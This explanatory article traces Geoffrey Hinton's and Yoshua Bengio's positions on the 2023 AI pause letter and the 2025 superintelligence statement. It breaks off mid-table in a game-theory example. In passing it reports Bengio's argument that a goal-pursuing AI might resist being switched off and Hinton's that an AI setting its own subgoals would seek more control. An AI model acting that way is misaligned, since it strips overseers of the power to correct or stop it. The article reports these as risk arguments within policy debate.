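# Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on pausing AI and prohibiting superintelligence

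## Hinton, Bengio and the public letters they were asked to sign

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists whose research on artificial neural networks helped to produce today's AI systems. Since 2023 both have warned that people may lose control of AI, and both have signed public calls for companies and governments to act. In March 2023 Bengio signed the pause letter, an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Hinton did not sign it, and called a pause unrealistic. In October 2025 both men signed the superintelligence statement, a much shorter text calling for a prohibition, with no end date, on developing AI that outperforms all humans.

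### Two careers in neural networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program that loosely imitates the brain. Nodes holding different values stand in for neurons, and the links between them stand in for synapses (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024). Training strengthens some links and weakens others until the network does its task well, so nobody has to write the rules for the task by hand. Hinton helped to develop backpropagation, one of the main training methods. The program calculates the error in the network's output and passes it backwards towards the input, adjusting the network to make the next answer more accurate.

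When Hinton began graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972, most of the field thought neural networks were a dead end. A 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had given researchers the impression that they were nonsense. "People thought I was just completely crazy," he recalled in *Neural Net Worth*, a 2019 profile in Communications of the ACM. Bengio and the French researcher Yann LeCun entered graduate school in the 1980s, when the idea was still unpopular, and worked together at Bell Labs in the early 1990s. Neural networks gained wide acceptance only in 2012, after Hinton and two students won the ImageNet challenge, a contest in identifying objects in photographs, by a large margin. Hinton credited larger datasets and faster processors for the change. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. LeCun's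 contributions included convolutional networks, which are efficient at recognising images and speech. Bengio's included word embeddings, which represent words as patterns of activity in a network and greatly improved machine translation.

Hinton spent about a decade at Google, where he became a vice president and engineering fellow, while keeping his ties to the University of Toronto. In October 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield of Princeton. The Academy highlighted his Boltzmann machine, a network that uses tools from statistical physics to learn from examples the typical features of a kind of data.

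By then Hinton had left Google. The Associated Press reported in May 2023, in a story carried by Fortune, that he had retired so that he could speak more freely. But Hinton told Jany Hejuan Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75 and only timed his departure so that he could talk openly to The New York Times on 1 May 2023 (*Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Zhao 2025). He still worked at Google when the pause letter came out in March. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team whom the company had forced out, told the Associated Press she was upset that he had not spoken up about present harms during his years of influence there.

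Bengio stayed in universities. He is a professor at the University of Montreal and founded Mila, the Quebec AI research institute, which he still directed in 2023. According to the Associated Press, he was the only one of the three laureates who had never taken a job with a technology giant, although he was advising Microsoft at the time of the Turing Award. He also had a longer record in public policy. He helped draft the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence in 2018 and sat on the Canadian government's advisory council on AI. For years he had warned about automated weapons, biased data and job losses. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build advanced AI that people can trust. It has CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

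In May 2023, Bengio said he and Hinton were "pretty much aligned" on the dangers of AI. He saw temperament as the main difference between them, describing Hinton as "kind of a pessimistic person" and himself as leaning towards optimism.

Hinton and Bengio came to agree because both changed their minds about how soon human-level AI might arrive. In 2019 Bengio still expected that it "might take a very long time". In July 2023, in his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that his estimate had shifted from between a few decades and a century to between a few years and a couple of decades, and that Hinton and LeCun had come to the same range. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he wrote that "motivated reasoning" had led him to play down colleagues' warnings for years, until the release of ChatGPT made this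 impossible to keep up. Hinton had long believed that computer models were weaker than the brain, but by May 2023 he regarded AI as a fairly close "existential threat", as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Shorter timelines made both men afraid of losing control of AI, for similar reasons. Bengio argued that an AI pursuing some goal may work out that it will fail if people switch it off, and so resist them. Hinton argued that an AI able to set its own subgoals would soon find that more control helps with almost any other goal. Neither thought that anyone yet knew how to prevent this, and Bengio told the senators that five years would probably be too little time for scientists and regulators to prepare.

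### Open letters and the Future of Life Institute

An open letter is a letter published for everyone to read, whoever it is addressed to. Modern open letters usually include a list of signatories, most of whom did not help write the text. They can sign it as written or decline.

Staff of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the pause letter after consulting a few experts, including Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The other signatories first learned of it when FLI asked them to sign, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Some then hedged their support in public, and FLI replied that signatories need not agree with the letter "a hundred percent". It also had to remove names that pranksters or opponents had added without permission. A signature is therefore fairly weak evidence of what a person thinks. A missing signature is weaker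 still, since someone may not sign because of the demand, the wording, the other signatories or an employer. Bengio's signature on the pause letter is stronger evidence than most, because he advised on the text. Otherwise, the two men's own statements are better evidence of their views than whether they signed.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit founded in 2014 by physicists, AI researchers and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. FLI's *About us* page gives its mission as steering powerful technologies "away from extreme, large-scale risks", and it works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start its research grants in 2015 and later signed the pause letter. FLI campaigns for laws, pays for research and commissions opinion polls, so it is an advocate in this debate.

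Open letters have been one of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) main tools from the start. Its list, *FLI Open Letters*, begins in 2015 and includes appeals on research priorities, autonomous weapons and a treaty banning nuclear arms. Before the pause letter, Bengio had signed FLI's Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which are guidelines for developing AI responsibly. The pause letter has 31,810 signatures, slightly fewer than FLI's older letter against autonomous weapons. The superintelligence statement has over 134,000, according to one of FLI's later counts.

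### Pause, moratorium, prohibition and regulation

People in this debate often use these words interchangeably, and much depends on the differences.

A pause is a halt on some AI development for a stated period. Companies may agree to it or a government may impose it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause of at least six months, and only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Other research and the sale of existing products could continue. Once the agreed period ran out, companies could resume training unless someone arranged an extension.

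A moratorium, as FLI used the word in 2023, is a pause that a government imposes. FLI asked the laboratories to pause voluntarily, and asked governments to "institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not do so quickly.

Unlike a pause, the prohibition in the superintelligence statement has no end date. It would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. A pause leaves those who want more time to make the case for it, whereas this prohibition puts the burden on those who want to go ahead. The ban would stay in place if they never persuaded scientists and the public.

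Even well-informed supporters have described the 2025 demand in conflicting ways. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported it under the heading of a "moratorium". Russell, who signed, said in FLI's press release that it was neither a ban nor a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition for lifting the prohibition, since many industries must show that a product is safe before selling it. It fits the second condition badly, because a company could satisfy every scientist and still have to wait for public support.

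Ordinary regulation leaves an activity legal and sets rules for it. The pause letter also proposed measures of this kind: a dedicated regulator, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, independent audits, and liability for harm. None of these would by itself stop a company from training a larger model.

FLI cited research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, as a precedent. In the 1970s biologists stopped certain experiments because they feared the hazards. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, scientists and government experts then ruled out some experiments and drew up safety rules for the others, and the field went on to grow quickly. The biologists had the advantage that, unlike the AI companies of 2023, they were not spending billions of dollars to beat one another to a product.

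### Superintelligence and the systems of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Such a system would have to be significantly better than the best person in nearly every field, so a chess program or a translation system would not qualify. FLI's own press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which FLI's website dates some months after the launch it announces, uses a looser definition, under which superintelligence need only beat all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system could meet that definition and still be worse than people at many tasks.

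Human-level AI is a lower standard than superintelligence. Bengio defined it for the Senate as AI comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, FLI used a closely related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), to mean systems that can compete with humanity's best at almost any task. AGI at that level would be close to superintelligence, and some writers treat the two as a single threshold.

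The systems of 2023 were well short of all this. Bengio thought ChatGPT had reached the milestone that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, when people struggle to tell a machine from a person in a text chat. But he judged its mastery of language to be partly superficial, its answers sometimes unreliable, and its reasoning incomplete. He and LeCun believed that researchers still lacked some principles of reasoning, though Bengio suspected a breakthrough was near. Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably known already. He pointed out that GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a human brain, yet held perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person.

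Both men also expected machines to surpass the human level soon after reaching it. Hinton based his argument for this on the hardware. Many copies of one model can run on different computers, each learning from different data. Because the copies are identical, they can share what they learn directly, so each gains the knowledge of all the others. People have to teach one another slowly, through language. A digital system also survives the failure of the machine it runs on, since its owners can load the same program onto another. Bengio repeated this argument to the Senate. It makes a strong case that a digital mind would learn more than a person could, but it is less clear that its judgement or planning would improve as fast as its knowledge. The argument also doesn't establish when machines would surpass people.

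The pause letter and the superintelligence statement therefore apply to different systems. In 2023 FLI wanted to stop companies from training the next generation of models, and it suggested the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure of a model's power. An inspector could in principle check that figure before training began. The 2025 statement concerns superintelligence, which nobody had built and which FLI defined by what it could do.

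### The documents and interviews in order

FLI dates the pause letter to 22 March 2023, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* reports that Bengio signed it a week later. The Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement of May 2023, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the launch of the superintelligence statement to 22 October 2025. In September 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reported that Hinton supported a slowdown, and Bengio spoke to the news agency AFP the same week.

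| Date | Document or interview | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Did not sign | Signed |
| 1 May 2023 | Interview with The New York Times | Spoke | No part |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | Signed | Signed |
| July 2025 | Interview with Hinton | Spoke | No part |
| 22 October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Signed | Signed |
| 14 September 2026 | Report of Hinton's call to slow AI | Spoke | No part |
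| 16 September 2026 | AFP interview | No part | Spoke |
| 8 October 2026 | Letter to employees of leading AI companies | No part | Wrote it |

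## Why Bengio signed the six-month pause letter in March 2023

Bengio advised on the letter's wording, and FLI listed him first among its prominent signatories, above Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. But his reasons for signing differed somewhat from the letter's, and he had little hope that the companies would comply.

### What the letter asked for

Someone worried about disinformation and someone worried about extinction could each find a reason to sign the letter. In less than two pages, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) accused AI laboratories of an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda, and whether they should automate every job, even the fulfilling ones. It also asked whether they should build nonhuman minds that might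 one day replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation. FLI wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not make these decisions. The footnotes cite both *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines might come to overpower humanity.

The letter makes its main demand, a halt on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, in one sentence. In its FAQ of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) stressed that this affected only a "very small pool of actors". The letter gives no way to measure "more powerful". FLI proposed training computation as a measure in the FAQ but named no figure. OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could only estimate the threshold.

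FLI asked for a pause of at least six months, but did not specify what should end it, or what should happen if the time ran out and nobody knew how to make stronger systems safe. Elsewhere in the letter, FLI set a much stricter rule, that developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be good and the risks "manageable". The greater the possible effects, the more confident people would have to be. Taken literally, this rule has no time limit, and it is closer to what FLI asked for in 2025 than to a six-month pause.

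The short period helped FLI answer critics who asked whether other countries would use the pause to catch up. FLI replied that six months was not long enough for that. But in the same FAQ, it conceded that the work on governance would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause long enough to finish that work might also have been long enough for a rival to catch up, and FLI would then have needed some way to hold the rival to the pause as well.

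FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". A company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors, and they have little reason to trust a promise they cannot check. But FLI did not specify in the letter who would do the checking or how. On 12 April, it published *Policymaking In The Pause*, a brief for governments that recommended outside audits, national AI agencies and regulation of access to computing power. That September, in an interview for the news site Semafor, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark proposed starting with the very large data centres where companies train their models, which use so much power that "you can detect it from space". He also wanted chip makers to know who their big customers were. Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but an inspector would still need to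 find out what its owner was training there.

FLI set no deadline for its fallback, a government moratorium, and did not name a government to impose it. Tegmark complained to Albergotti that the United States had no regulation of AI. American officials would therefore have had to find or pass a law allowing a moratorium before they could impose one.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) proposed a long list of work for the pause, though six months would have been little time for any one of these jobs. AI laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote, FLI cited the OECD's AI principles as a precedent, but those principles require only that a system pose no "unreasonable safety risk", a much weaker standard. Researchers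 were meanwhile to turn from building larger models to making existing ones more accurate, easier to interpret and more robust. Developers would also help policymakers set up the new regulator and the other measures FLI wanted, including public money for safety research and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption from AI.

FLI defended its demand by quoting OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased their computing power. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now." It also listed technologies that society had held back before: human cloning, changes to inheritable human genes, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. However, none of these cases involved rival companies agreeing to stop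 for a few months and then carry on.

### Acceleration, competition and slow laws

Soon after signing, Bengio wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". An "unexpected acceleration" had changed his opinion. Machines could now converse well enough to pass for people, which he considered a "critical threshold". Later in 2023 he told The New Yorker Radio Hour that his own expectations had been far off. He said most AI researchers had expected systems as capable as ChatGPT and GPT-4 to take perhaps another 10 or 20 years, and human-level AI perhaps 50.

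He also thought that ChatGPT had changed how companies behaved. Over the previous decade, corporate AI researchers had developed what Bengio called "good habits of transparency and open science". With the commercial stakes now higher, he feared that companies would drop these habits and rush. Less cautious companies could get ahead by cutting back on prudence and ethical oversight. He suspected that many people inside the companies disliked this and hoped for regulation that would hold everyone to the same rules. FLI similarly guessed in its FAQ that the leading laboratories would like a pause but felt pressure to keep going.

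Bengio thought governments could not keep up with AI. Societies take time to adapt, he wrote, and legislators take time to pass laws and build regulatory bodies. He wanted to slow the development of the largest AI systems and speed up regulation.

Rules matter more to Bengio's argument than the pause does. A six-month pause delays AI development by six months. Once it ends, companies develop AI as fast as before, and lawmakers are no better prepared unless they have used the time. This may be why Bengio writes mostly about slowing down and regulating AI in his post, and little about how a pause would work. He saw the letter as a way to "raise awareness quickly" and start a wider public debate.

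Bengio did not want to stop AI research, and he pointed out that the letter concerned only systems that nobody had developed yet. Society already regulates chemicals, aircraft, drugs and cars, and he thought computers now had enough influence to need similar regulation, even if this meant "a certain slowdown in technological progress". He also repeated his earlier call for public investment in AI for health research and for fighting climate change, which private companies tend to neglect. He considered such specialised systems far less open to misuse than general ones like GPT-4.

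### Misuse, concentrated power and "long-termism"

In the spring of 2023, Bengio worried more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In his post, he addressed whether the letter's tone was too alarmist, and replied that FLI had not claimed that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, which "would be technically wrong". He said the likely danger was that people would use these tools and their successors with bad intentions, or without understanding the consequences. His main example was that someone could use machines that pass for human beings to manipulate public opinion, especially by spreading disinformation.

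Bengio also feared that powerful AI would concentrate power in a few individuals, companies or countries. He said this would endanger democracy, which means power to the people. He also thought it threatened market competition and the already fragile balance of security between states. A six-month pause would have done little about this, since OpenAI would have kept its position and could have continued selling GPT-4. Bengio wanted regulation and international treaties to address the problem, and compared them to the control of nuclear weapons after the Second World War.

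Loss of control appears less prominently in the post. Bengio wrote that there was "no guarantee" against someone building dangerous autonomous systems whose behaviour departs from human goals and values. He classed this as a longer-term risk, harder to predict than political manipulation, and thought that researchers should study both. To answer the charge that fears about AI were science fiction, he cited harms that researchers had already documented, such as discrimination, and autonomous drones that can kill, but did not mention rogue machines.

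Bengio took care to distance himself from longtermism. Longtermists hold that protecting the distant future is among the most important moral tasks, because far more people may live then than are alive now. The idea has influenced many who work on the risk of human extinction. As soon as the letter came out, experts criticised some of the campaign's supporters for their links to longtermism, as Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported. Bengio replied that signing a letter on one subject did not commit him to everything the other signatories believed. He disagreed with much of what longtermists had written about existential and long-term risks.

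His disagreement was about how to weigh risks. Bengio proposed judging each one by the size of its impact and its estimated probability. He argued that the further off a danger is, the less certain anyone can be about it, so a remote catastrophe should not take priority over the more tangible harm to people alive today, whom he called "flesh and blood beings who are suffering today".

This rule favours present harms only as long as the catastrophe seems remote. Once someone believes it could happen within a few years, the discount for distance mostly disappears and the catastrophe's enormous size begins to outweigh present harms. Bengio seems to have moved in that direction within months. In his interview with The New Yorker Radio Hour, he again began with the short-term threat to democracy. But he then named loss of control as a risk of the coming years, with "potentially even more catastrophic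 impacts", and said that something smarter than humans might arrive in as few as five years. He gave the example of Auto-GPT, a new program that let a chatbot pursue a goal by setting its own subgoals. His explanation for signing had already changed from the one he wrote just after signing, and it may reflect his views at the time of the interview as much as his motives in March.

### A slim hope

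In his post, Bengio asked whether the letter would convince the technology giants to slow down. He answered that "even if the hope is slim", it was worth starting a discussion that included the whole of society, because people would have to make collective choices about these tools in the coming years.

Bengio compared AI with climate change when discussing whether six months was enough. He argued that scientists and activists have not changed the world's course but should not give up, because "every step in the right direction can be helpful". The comparison suits public debate better than it suits the pause. A country that cuts its emissions reduces the total damage at least a little even if its neighbours do nothing, but a laboratory that stops training may only hand its lead to a less careful competitor, as Bengio's own account of competition implies. His argument therefore requires either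 that most laboratories stop together or that the public discussion is worth having by itself, and he mainly defended the discussion.

Mila reported similar remarks from the press conference he held with FLI after the letter's release. "Let's slow down," he urged, asking for better guardrails, international talks, and ways to audit large systems. He said six months would not be enough to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere". He called the letter "just the beginning" and said more ambitious and better thought-out proposals would have to follow. He evidently did not consider the six-month pause an adequate policy even while promoting it.

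In the post, Bengio did not explain how to bring in countries that might refuse to stop, which is a large gap. Hinton objected to the letter because he thought the research would simply move to China (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). Bengio gave a partial answer on The New Yorker Radio Hour, where he said he expected countries to negotiate out of self-interest, to avoid catastrophes in which everyone loses, much as the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to reduce the risk of nuclear war. He conceded that the two cases were "not exactly the same thing". Such talks would also have taken far longer than six months.

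### Why other people signed

Published counts of the letter's signatures are consistent, with one exception. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 in Fortune on the morning of 29 March. FLI's own count was 27,565 on 5 May 2023. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, put it at more than 30,000 on the first anniversary, and the counter on FLI's website stood at 31,810 in 2026. The exception is Struckman and Kupiec (2023), who wrote in *Why They're Worried* that the letter had collected over 50,000 signatures in less than two months, without giving a source. Their total may have included names FLI had not yet checked, but FLI's dated counts are safer to use.

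Prominent signatories included John Hopfield, who later shared the Nobel Prize with Hinton, and Valérie Pisano, who ran Mila with Bengio. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, and Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, also signed. So did three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, including a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The list FLI published in May contains nobody from OpenAI.

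Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to know why the less famous experts had signed. For a course in the spring of 2023, they emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find. They also emailed nearly every early signatory from MIT, since they expected messages from an MIT address to get past spam filters. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 signatories, and those without time could fill in one of two online forms instead. The participants came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

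Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that "anybody that signed that letter would actually expect a six-month pause". Some disagreed with the text. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

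Struckman and Kupiec also found that a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. They gave no exact figures for this or for how many had expected a pause. "Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi told them. He was more concerned about dangers that already existed. Others talked about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, and the power of a few large companies. A minority did fear extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, and he thought it unsafe to develop anything stronger than GPT-4.

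They shared the belief that companies were moving too fast. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the release of systems that their makers did not understand "just bad engineering". Most also hoped to reach a particular audience. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would give cautious companies some cover. Winfield was counting on regulators, because he thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Others mainly wanted the public to pay attention. Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, told the students he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulations, even if the moratorium failed.

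The sample is small. Only about a quarter of the people the students approached took part, and they may have been unusually keen to explain their reservations. FLI had personally invited many of the early signatories, so they may also differ from the tens of thousands who signed later. The study therefore cannot show what most signatories believed, but it does show that a serious researcher could sign without expecting a pause or fearing extinction. Bengio is not among the participants Struckman and Kupiec named, but his blog post gives reasons similar to those in their interviews. He too was worried mainly about misuse and power, and signed to start a debate.

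### No pause, and a louder debate

The laboratories did not pause. Ten weeks after the letter, the Future of Life Institute (2023) saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and thought that competition had intensified. When the six months were up, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead". A year after the letter was published, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, who helped organise the letter, wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up, with vast investments in the infrastructure for training even larger models.

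Two of the letter's most prominent supporters later said that they had never expected a pause. According to Mollman, Musk told a technology conference in France on 16 June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to put his opinion on the record. Tegmark told Albergotti in September, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." He believed that many people were anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of being called Luddites, and his main goal had been to make it safe for them to speak.

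Both men said this after the pause had failed to happen, when it was convenient to say they had expected that. On 31 March the Future of Life Institute had described its "central hope" as a pause in which the racing companies would coordinate on how to proceed more safely. Tegmark may well have been candid, since one can hope for a pause without expecting it. There is better evidence for Bengio's doubts, because he wrote of a "slim" hope soon after signing. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews, mostly conducted in April 2023, also suggest that such doubts were common among the signatories from early on.

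Some people in the industry had read the letter in much the same way. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in March that its supporters probably intended it as a "conversation starter". He called the difficulty "a collective action problem", meaning that each company might benefit if they all slowed down, but none wanted to slow down alone. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, told the Financial Times in June that a pause was "not plausibly implementable".

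The letter did well as a conversation starter. Axios wrote that it had "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". Tegmark pointed to US Senate hearings and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. In the year after the letter, President Biden signed an executive order that directed developers to share safety test results with the government, twenty-eight countries at a summit in Britain promised to cooperate on AI safety, and the European Parliament passed the AI Act, a general law on AI.

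It is hard to establish how much of this the letter caused. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming and impressing people anyway, and other warnings followed within weeks. The AI Act, which FLI had been supporting, was already under discussion when the letter came out. The clearest evidence of a direct effect is FLI's own statement that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had used the letter to press governments for faster progress on AI ethics.

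Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter's supporters had lost credibility with AI developers, whose cooperation they would need. He told Axios that they were "virtue signaling", as if only they cared about humanity.

FLI's aims also shifted. By September Aguirre was speaking of "slowing down" AI development and saw the British summit as the best chance to do so. He dismissed the voluntary safety commitments the White House had obtained from companies as "not nearly up to the task". In March 2023 FLI had appealed to the laboratories first, and to governments only if the laboratories failed to act. A year later Aguirre concluded that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside", and he appealed to lawmakers.

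## Why Hinton did not sign the pause letter

Hinton said he did not sign because he still worked at Google in March 2023 and did not want to criticise AI companies in public before he left. From May, when he could speak freely, he gave a second reason, that nobody could make a pause happen. By then he was warning that AI might wipe out humanity, a fear that many signatories did not share.

### Hinton's last weeks at Google

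Hinton said he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit, and FLI published the pause letter about a month before he left Google. He gave notice in April and made his departure public on 1 May. Metz (2023), in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, reported that Hinton had signed neither the pause letter nor a second letter on the risks of AI, which nineteen current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had published a few days after the first.

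Google does not seem to have silenced Hinton. He told Bennett and Cuevas of the PBS NewsHour that he could have spoken freely as an employee, but that people who work for a company "tend to self-censor". In a second interview, PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he treated it as dishonest to take a company's money and then ignore its interests when talking to the media. However, three DeepMind researchers did sign the pause letter, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed the academic society's letter.

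Hinton had also stayed off an earlier open letter. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed one against the company's work with the US military. The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023) reports that Hinton objected to the work too, but did not sign and instead spoke privately to Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder. In 1987 he had left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada, partly because the US military paid for much of his research. Bengio told the newspaper that Hinton was free to raise the alarm without resigning from Google, but felt unable to because of his "sense of loyalty".

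Hinton's alarm was also recent. In the PBS interview of 9 May, he said he had become convinced only "a couple months ago" that digital systems had a better way of learning than the brain, which puts the change close to the date of the letter. However, The Spectator Australia's *‘We may be history’* (2023) reported that on 1 May he told a journalist he had been unable to sleep for months. He was probably already worried when the letter came out, but he may not yet have decided what he wanted anyone to do about it.

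It is not clear whether Hinton refused a request to sign or simply did not volunteer. FLI personally invited many of the early signatories, and he would have been an obvious person to approach, but neither he nor FLI seems to have said publicly that it invited him. When interviewers asked why he had not signed, he criticised the letter's demand and did not mention an invitation. He could have signed without one, since anyone could add their name on FLI's website.

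Hinton's job cannot explain why he did not sign the letter after 1 May. FLI was still collecting signatures, and the total grew by several thousand over the following year. He signed the extinction statement on 30 May, so he was willing by then to sign a public warning. The reasons he gave that month for rejecting a pause are better evidence of what he thought of the letter.

### Why Hinton thought nobody would stop

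Hinton based his case largely on competition. At EmTech Digital, a technology conference, on 3 May, he described an earlier pause that had failed. Google had developed the transformer, the network design behind modern chatbots, by 2017. For several years it kept its most capable systems from the public because it feared bad consequences and harm to its reputation. Hinton called this period a "holiday", according to the transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*. It lasted only while Google had a clear lead. Once OpenAI had built similar systems with Microsoft's money, and Microsoft had decided to release them, he thought Google had little choice but to follow. He also told Hern (2023), in *‘We’ve discovered the secret of immortality’*, that if a competitor releases such a system, "there's nothing you can do but do the same".

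The history supports Hinton's view that one company's restraint is fragile. But Google had held back its products while its researchers went on building larger models. FLI's pause would have let companies keep selling their existing products while they stopped training anything stronger. Companies would have given up future products but kept their present income, so this might have been somewhat easier for them to accept than holding back products, though it would have been harder for outsiders to see.

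Hinton thought countries were in the same position as companies. "If they paused in the West, China wouldn't pause," he told The Spectator Australia, and he saw no chance "whatsoever" of a pause. The next day he gave CNN (2023) the same reason for not signing the letter, and added that it was very hard to verify whether people were still working on AI. At EmTech he argued that the military uses of AI alone would be enough to keep governments from stopping, because armies would use AI in weapons and no government would want to fall behind.

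Hinton seems to have given great weight to the difficulty of verifying a pause. Deseret News reported an interview with the radio programme The World in which he compared AI research with nuclear tests. Countries can verify that others are not testing bombs, he said, but it would be "almost impossible" to verify that nobody was doing AI research in secret. This argument is strongest for research in general, which a few people can do with ordinary computers. FLI asked to pause only the largest training runs, which need enormous data centres that are much easier to find than a small research group.

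Hinton often argued against a broader demand than the letter made. He described the letter to CNN as a petition to "stop working on AI", and told the EmTech audience that it was "silly" to sign petitions asking people to stop. FLI had asked a handful of companies to stop one activity for six months. His argument about competition still applies to that request, because a company could lose its lead in six months, but his argument about secret research applies much less.

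Hinton also expected AI systems to be useful for reading medical scans quickly and accurately, helping design better materials for solar cells, and predicting floods and earthquakes. "So, they are going to be developed," he told PBS. "There is no way that's going to be stopped." On 5 May he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" in Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*.

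Hinton told the EmTech audience that for anyone who took the existential risk seriously, as he now did, "it might be quite sensible to just stop developing these things", but he thought it naive to expect this to happen. Six months later Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker asked him why people shouldn't just unplug AI. In the broadcast version, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he answered that it was "not unreasonable" to say that people would be better off without AI, just as they might have been better off without fossil fuels. He said that no single nation could stop it, because nations compete. A very powerful world government might "possibly" manage it, he said, "if the UN really worked", but he then doubted this too because AI was so useful, and concluded that it was "far too late".

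People with money in AI had reason to like this conclusion. Fortune (2023) reported that in March Pichai had agreed that governments should regulate AI but did not support a moratorium. At EmTech, a questioner pointed out that Hinton had invested some of his own money in Cohere, an AI company whose chief executive also rejected the pause. But self-interest does not explain Hinton's position very well. He had just given up a senior post at Google to tell the public that the AI industry might destroy humanity, which was unlikely to help his investments. His argument should also be judged on its merits, regardless of who gains from it.

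### A worked example with two developers

Hinton's argument is a version of the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

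| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too, but 4 by racing. If B races, A gets nothing by pausing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

Now suppose that somebody imposes a penalty of 2 on any developer that races.

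| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
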